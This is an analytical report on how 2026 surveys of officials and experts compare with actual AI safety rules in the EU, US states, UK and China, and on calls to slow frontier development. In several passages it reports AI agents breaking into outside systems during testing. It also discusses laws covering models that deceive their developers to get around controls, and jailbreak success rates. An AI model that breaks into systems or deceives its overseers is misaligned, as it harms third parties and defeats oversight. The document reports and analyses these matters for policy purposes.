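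When asked directly about speed and safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, so the 61% does not amount to support for slowing down. Respondents had clearer preferences about what kind of AI to build. Only 10% wanted to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what frontier companies are trying to make.

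Respondents' median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as close to professional forecasts, citing Metaculus and the AI Futures Project. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel that spring gave 2050, 18 years later. The panel's definition was stricter because it included a limit on cost, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

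### Companies' claims, regulatory capture and the law

Asked an open question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, many respondents wrote that the government has too few technical experts and depends on the companies that sell to it. One warned that this lets companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". This is a fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the people meant to supervise it.

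Others wrote that the government can't check what companies tell it because it has too little money for testing, no independent evaluation process and no reliable way to measure what frontier models can do. Officials then have to take a company's word for how a system will behave before they put it to military use. An American government institute did help test GPT-5 before its release, so the complaint is probably about the scale of testing, and about military systems in particular.

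Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no counts for these two concerns, so "many respondents" could mean 15 people or 50. They used a language model to help find common themes and then read the answers themselves.

Asked how well different measures would reduce catastrophic risks, 74% of practitioners rated model testing and evaluation four or five out of five, the highest share for any measure. A summary box gives the figure for testing as 79%, perhaps because it leaves out people who were unsure. International coordination had the lowest share, at 44%. In the 2024 survey of AI experts, between 62% and 87% thought third-party audits before deployment would be effective. The two surveys' questions aren't identical, but practitioners and AI specialists both seem to rate outside checks on models highly.

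Legal and regulatory frameworks were chosen by 48% of respondents as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, second only to slow response at 59%. Respondents could have chosen this option because they thought laws were missing or because they wanted fewer restrictions. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, presented legal frameworks as an impediment to dealing with the threats, which suggests that laws get in the way. The written comments point more towards missing laws, and one respondent described "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use".

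A subgroup of 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered a more specific question about regulating AI cyber risks. Fifteen preferred a mix of federal minimum standards and rules for each sector, 13 preferred sector standards alone, and 11 wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The Institute for Security and Technology added these three groups together and announced 93% support for "mandatory regulations", although the report explicitly described only the last option as mandatory. Some of the others probably wanted binding rules too, but the published categories don't show how many.

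### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

CFR's survey drew less on people in government. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses received between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited its own members and members of a global network of foreign policy institutes. Among the roughly 230 who described themselves, 12% (about 28 people) worked for a national government and 10% worked for AI laboratories or infrastructure companies. Most (84%) lived in North America, and 41% were 65 or older.

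In the Council on Foreign Relations' survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents were asked what will happen by 2035, not which safeguards should exist. More than 80% expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, with a very high bar for full coherence: all major countries following common rules, with enforcement. If the United States and China agreed to test models for help with biological weapons but disagreed about everything else, many experts would still put the world on the fragmented half of the scale. The result is therefore compatible with some useful agreements.

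Only 5% thought domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, would keep pace with AI. The question was about "different countries" in general in 2035, so the result doesn't assess any one government. It also doesn't assess how institutions are doing now, although Brandt and Segal describe it that way at one point.

The Council on Foreign Relations' summary of its survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, also overstates one result. It reports that more than 70% of respondents call a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". The survey had asked what effect various events would have if they happened. Over 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding treaty, but these answers don't show how likely respondents thought either event was.

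The experts were divided over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, about 46% expected the ability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% of respondents chose a score near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps may disagree about whether better models will continue to need ever more computing power, which few can afford.

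Expectations also differed by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration but only 32% of those aged 65 and over. The large number of older respondents hardly affects the total, though, because the share expecting concentration would be about 49% if the three age groups were the same size.

Because of this disagreement about how many frontier developers there will be, two experts who both want strict rules could recommend quite different ones. Inspecting every developer is feasible if there are three of them in two countries. If there are dozens, including some in states that refuse inspectors, a government might do better to spend its money on defences against misuse.

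CFR also asked what would most likely produce a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. The most common answer was an agreement between the United States and China, ahead of processes led by the European Union or the United Nations. The question assumed that a framework would emerge, so the answers don't show whether these experts expect one. CFR itself calls a deal "a dim prospect".

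The practitioners IST surveyed had similarly mixed views. While 54% thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the two countries, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Given the low rating for international coordination, some of those who wanted agreements must have doubted that these would have much effect.

Regulatory capture came up in both surveys. CFR lists it among its respondents' top concerns, with job losses and democratic backsliding, but those were three of only four concerns named in the questionnaire. IST's respondents raised it without being given a list, which is better evidence that people in this field worry about capture, even though nobody published a count.

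### Legislators, local officials and civil servants

The best samples of elected officials come from local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed random samples of county, municipal and township officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and support for regulation rose sharply:

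| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Over the same year, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though the surveys can't rule out other causes.

Across both years, 72% of officials thought regulation ensuring that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" would benefit the country. That statement is hard to oppose and, like many of GovAI's statements, includes no drawbacks. Fewer officials (52%) supported a more concrete measure, checking AI hiring tools for bias. Local officials such as township supervisors have no power over frontier developers, and 57% of those surveyed thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. More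 than half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

State legislators do have such power, but few answer surveys. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 offices (about 2%) replied. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only 45% said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Nearly all of GovAI's experts wanted developers to assess risks before releasing a model, but they were asked a year and a half later, and about what companies should do rather than what the law should require. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between recommending a practice and requiring it by law more than a difference between legislators and experts.

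Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators voted, which is a useful check on their survey answers. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But in 2021, Colorado passed a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing on a straight party-line vote. In 2019, Illinois had passed a bill with support from both parties that required companies to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, the state passed an amendment that required companies to report applicants' race if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. Some Republicans voted against the amendment, although it had no means of enforcement. Legislators who agreed that AI poses a problem no longer agreed once a bill imposed a specific duty or touched on race.

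More recent surveys of legislators are small. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll that drew 40 replies from the state's General Assembly. Most respondents used AI in their work, but they were undecided about how to regulate it and who should do so. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 200 civil servants involved in federal IT decisions. Its survey covers how agencies adopt and oversee AI in their own cybersecurity, not what the government should require of developers.

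No published survey appears to have asked officials and AI researchers identical questions about safeguards at about the same time. The state legislators' survey comes closest, because Jacobson and colleagues copied many questions word for word from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' earlier study of the public and experts. But they used the answers mainly to compare Democrats with Republicans, and all the answers date from before ChatGPT. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the reports of US state AI committees with risks listed in the research literature. Committee reports are closer to an official position than survey answers are, but they don't show disagreement among the members.

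The missing survey would not be hard to design, since a research team could give GovAI's existing statements to both officials and AI researchers in the same month. Getting officials to answer is harder. According to Mauro, Williams said that the Forecasting Research Institute had found the national security community very difficult to reach before IST managed to do so.

### Private opinion and official policy

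Even a perfect survey of officials would not establish their government's position, since anonymous answers don't commit anyone to a policy. Policy results from bargaining between departments, the priorities of elected leaders, and pressure from companies and voters. Former officials have no say in it, and serving officials have to carry it out whether or not they agree.

IST's results differ from American policy most clearly on speed. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Only 29% of IST's respondents leaned towards speed over safety, even though nearly half of those with government experience had worked at the Department of Defense.

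The comparison is more mixed on red lines, meaning uses of AI that respondents would forbid whatever the benefit:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI may not carry out cyber operations on its own | 67% |
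| AI may not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Opinion and policy agree on nuclear launch, because the United States already keeps that decision with people. The bottom two rows cover restrictions similar to those that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over when their contract talks broke down in early 2026. Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government would not accept them. A majority of IST's respondents supported a red line in each area, but the majority on surveillance was 52% of 111 people, which is too close to half to show clear opposition to the government's position.

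In 2023 the UK government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, each covering its own sector. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs about this for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), and UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that only 6% thought those regulators had the necessary skills. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports a figure of 7% among Conservatives, whose government had proposed the plan.

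The approach continued despite their doubts and a change of government. In a written answer of February 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Labour minister said that nearly all AI should be regulated where people use it, and that the government had promised to help regulators do this.

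## How government rules compare with the safeguards experts favour

Five safeguards allow a fairly direct comparison between expert opinion and government policy. At least 49 of the 51 respondents to GovAI's 2023 survey agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before release, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission a third-party audit and report accidents. Experts also widely favour protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

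The table shows what six governments required of frontier developers in late 2026. "Own plan" means a large developer must publish a plan for the safeguard and follow it, but decides most of what the plan contains.

| | Risk assessment | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Third-party audit | Incident reporting | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Required | Required | In a voluntary code, with exceptions | Required | Required |
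| US federal government | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule |
| California | Own plan | Own plan | Disclosure only | Required | Own plan |
| New York (from January 2027) | Own plan | Own plan | Disclosure only | Required | Own plan |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No AI-specific rule | Voluntary |
| China | Required for public services, mainly on content | Voluntary | None | Required for cybersecurity incidents in general | No AI-specific rule |

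None of the six has a law requiring an outside audit of every frontier model. An earlier version of California's 2025 law would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

The British entries reflect the government's policy of regulating nearly all AI at the point of use. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

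In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator since August 2023. The assessment mostly covers banned political content, discrimination and personal data, so a model could pass without a serious test of whether it could help someone make a virus. Since November 2025, companies have also had to report major cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. That rule would cover a theft of model weights from a developer's network, but probably not a dangerous capability found in the developer's own tests.

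### Who enforces the European rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission says providers must also notify it when they know they are developing such a model.

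Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, which explains how to meet these duties. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Under the code, but not the Act, companies agree to have independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. A developer can therefore comply fully without an outside test. Outside tests also cover the model but not the company's management.

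The Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model and order corrective measures. The law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a journalist asked the Commission what the AI Act allowed it to do. The spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late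 November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to examine models, which would make its power to recall them less useful. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

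The AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's duties for frontier developers on schedule. The reported delay to the Act concerns separate rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

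### One break-in under different laws

Incident reporting is the only safeguard in the table that the EU, California, New York and China all require, but they require reports of different things. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers during a security test and copies some files, but nobody gets hurt. Similar incidents happened several times in the summer of 2026.

A company that has signed the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to the AI Office within five days. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, and the developer may have been testing a version it had not released there. Cornelißen says the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

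California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

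The break-in would probably not count, because the law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

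Deception must be reported only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it. An agent that openly broke into the servers would therefore not trigger a report, though an engineer elsewhere would want to know about it. GovAI's experts wanted developers to report near misses as well as accidents.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York had no such duty in force in late 2026.

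The EU and California also set different computing thresholds, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under California's law. Any fixed computing threshold becomes less reliable as developers learn to train better models with less computing power, because a highly capable model could then stay below it.

### The June order and its 30 days

The US federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that told agencies to design a framework for testing the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out how it works:

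1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

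The order sets 30 days as the maximum period of access, so a developer that offered two days would be within the framework. The period ends when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often describe this as 30 days of access before release, which is stronger than the order's wording on both points. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

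The government had considered a longer period. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The Biden administration had earlier ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped that order on his first day back in office, according to an AFP report in Aletihad (2026).

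*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the new framework by the August deadline. But the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, discussed which models it might cover. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the paper's full title. Whether that description is fair depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part, which is hard to judge while the terms are secret.

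The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role in both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it, which leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, carry out the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take more time and money. There may be good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The government could still publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

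Compared with the experts' list, the framework offers a dangerous-capability evaluation for only one danger. The statement that GovAI's experts endorsed also covered manipulation and a model's attempts to gain power. The June order's benchmark doesn't measure either of these, or help with biological weapons.

### The September accord and the June shutdown

A second, broader voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The controls should cover cybersecurity and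 biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.

The accord's text contains much of what GovAI's experts asked for in 2023, including an outside audit, which no law in the table requires. But the auditors report to the company's board, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. If an auditor found a serious flaw and the board did nothing, nobody would have to tell a regulator.

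*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that signatories and officials disagreed about what the accord amounted to. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

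A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promises an audit and skips it could, for example, face a claim that it misled customers or investors. That gives the accord a little legal force, although someone outside the company would first have to discover the breach.

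The most forceful federal action of 2026 used a different power, export control. A directive on 12 June suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks later the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and within days it dropped the remaining restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them.

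The federal government forced two models off the market in the same month that it ruled out any requirement to test models before release. A safety regime designed in advance would more likely require those tests and avoid sudden shutdowns, because a warning before release is less disruptive for everyone. The episode also shows that the US has some binding rules. Export law gives the government a blunt power that it can use at very short notice, with no published standard for when a model is too dangerous.

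### Washington against the states

The binding American rules come from the states, so these safeguards depend heavily on whether the federal government succeeds in limiting state AI laws. Congress can override, or preempt, a state law by passing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump issued an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding.

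A president's order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to win in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns biased decisions, not catastrophic risk, so a ruling against it would not necessarily affect California's rules for frontier developers.

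Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules for one model. That argument is weaker against the two existing frontier laws, because New York rewrote its law to follow California's. The main objection to preemption is that if Congress overrode the state laws before a federal replacement was in force, none of the five safeguards would be compulsory anywhere in the United States.

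Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that the United States still had no mandatory national framework for AI by September 2026, although several bills were before Congress. Democrats then did well in the November midterm elections. WilmerHale expects this to lead to more congressional investigations of AI companies, and advises companies to review their exposure in states with new attorneys general. Investigations can expose bad practice, but they don't require companies to test or report.

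### What governments declared at four summits

Governments have also made joint declarations on AI at a series of international summits:

| Summit | What governments declared | Who joined and who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and countries should study the risks together | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
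| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments would work on shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the United States and the United Kingdom declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More people should share in AI's benefits, and AI should be secure and trustworthy | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China |

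None of these declarations was legally binding. The number of signatories grew over the four summits, while the content on catastrophic risk shrank. The Bletchley Park declaration contained the plainest warning and the Seoul documents the most specific plan, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, with nearly opposite complaints. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. At the summit, US vice president JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

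The most useful result may have come from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 of them, including one from China, promised to protect unreleased model weights and to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would test for them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had published such a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. California then made a similar practice compulsory for large developers. The GovAI team described roughly this path from company practice to law.

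Some governments want to go further. Finland and Norway lead a 22-country initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backs the initiative, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance.

### A report that governments support but do not vote on

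The Bletchley Park summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Its advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its secretariat comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

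National governments nominate panel members, who comment on drafts. Bengio and colleagues stress that the panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any particular policy. The chair has final responsibility for the text, which need not represent the view of any government that supports it. This differs from the United Nations climate panel, where governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. The AI report can come out sooner and present unwelcome findings more plainly, but governments do not agree to anything by nominating a panel member.

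The report's senior advisers include people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned of extinction, while Arvind Narayanan argues that AI is a "normal technology" and Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its questions. Their involvement makes the report harder to dismiss as the view of one side, though it doesn't mean they endorse every sentence.

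Its November 2025 update has two findings that bear directly on the five safeguards. The update reports that skilled attackers could still get past models' protections about half the time when they had ten attempts, which suggests that a developer should not rely on a model's refusals alone. It also reports that three leading developers had added stronger protections to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. This suggests that tests before release can change what a developer does. A reader could use both findings to argue for compulsory testing, but the report leaves that step to governments.

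Developers change their models so often that researchers struggle to measure whether a safeguard works in realistic conditions. A government reluctant to regulate can cite this uncertainty as a reason to wait.

### Do the United States and China agree?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, argues optimistically that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It says the powers agree most strongly on evaluating models before release.

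The US and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, and in November 2024 their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Preventing a terrorist from building a virus is in both governments' interest whichever country leads in AI, so cooperation on it would not require much trust.

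There is less evidence of agreement on the other risks. The article's heading refers to four risks that "nobody disputes", but its text describes the fourth as the most debated. According to Uuk, Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", which is hard to reconcile with the United States and China sharing a view of loss of control. However, the September accord mentions monitoring of alignment and unintended break-ins, so the administration treats some misbehaviour by AI systems as real. As reported, neither the accord nor the June order covers manipulation.

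The article's examples of testing rules are weaker than laws. The American framework is voluntary and covers only cyberattacks. One Chinese example, a framework the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with the consultancy Concordia, "requires" tests for extreme risks before release. But the lab wrote that requirement for itself, and it doesn't bind other Chinese developers. The other Chinese example, a safety framework from the national standards committee TC260, offers guidance. China's compulsory assessment, described above, mainly covers content.

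According to the article, there is also a rough consensus that models need scrutiny if they are trained with more than about 10^26 operations. The article mentions the EU's systemic-risk duties but not that they start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that level.

Officials in both the United States and China worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and both governments encourage some testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither government requires all its frontier developers to run such tests, and neither has a way to check the other's results. If a Chinese developer found that its model could design a pathogen, no published rule would require it to tell anyone in the United States, and an American developer would not have to tell anyone in China. A shared protocol on terrorists would improve on this.

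### Why governments have held back

American officials most often mention competition. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the May draft of the testing order, and the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* quotes the explanation: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody". The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump worried the draft "could have been a blocker". The signed order rejects stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

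Competition with China is a stronger argument against some safeguards than others. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a 90-day wait before release could use up half of a developer's lead, and a 30-day wait a sixth, unless the tests run alongside other preparations. Reporting an incident takes a few days of staff time and doesn't delay anything. Protecting model weights helps a country stay ahead, because a rival that stole them would have the finished model. An administration worried mainly about China therefore has a good reason to resist long waits, but a weak one for having no rules on incident reports or weight security.

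Cost and readiness matter more in Europe. The Commission originally proposed to delay its high-risk rules until technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready, because companies can't easily follow rules without standards that explain how. The EU has not used this reason to delay the duties it places on frontier developers. Virkkunen argues that regulation and innovation don't conflict, and that well-designed rules build the trust innovation depends on.

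In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits. He argued that rules based on a model's size and training cost could give the public "a false sense of security", since a smaller model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous. A year later he signed a less strict law that also defines frontier models by the computing power used in training. This suggests that the first bill's stricter requirements mattered at least as much as its threshold.

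The British government prefers to have existing regulators oversee AI, partly because they know their own sectors. A medical regulator, for example, judges medical AI. This works for harms that appear in a particular use, but it is less suited to a stolen model or a system that can help design weapons, because no hospital or bank regulator is responsible for either.

Chinese leaders usually describe their aim as balancing development with security. In practice, they have put security first in controlling what chatbots may tell the public, where they set firm rules early. So far, most tests for catastrophic risks are covered only by guidance or left to the laboratories. The government's priorities differ from those of the surveyed experts, but it has shown that a government can make AI companies complete an assessment before release when it considers the risk important enough.

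## Whether to slow frontier AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This statement was easier for companies to sign than the letter because it committed nobody to any action. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

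In 2026 company leaders and researchers returned to the harder question of how fast frontier AI should be developed. Governments already require parts of several safeguards that experts favour, but the US government has openly refused to slow development. Not all experts support a slowdown, and those who do mean different things by it.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

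The request concerns only AI systems that do AI research. The signatories fear that such systems could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They also write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down at once. They do not name a particular tool, set a deadline or describe what should trigger a slowdown.

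SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. A copy of the list from that day shows that 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. The total later reached 1,386. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

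The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, but, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to change its pace. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance that the world will ever need to slow AI down could reasonably sign, because an international inspection system has to be set up before it is needed.

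Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that a badly designed one could make things worse. The 1,386 signatures therefore can't be counted as votes for a slowdown, though some signatories clearly want one.

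The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts, did call for a slowdown that month. It proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone could sign the employees' statement and still reject that date.

### The warnings of September

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. By late July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

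On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both, along with Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

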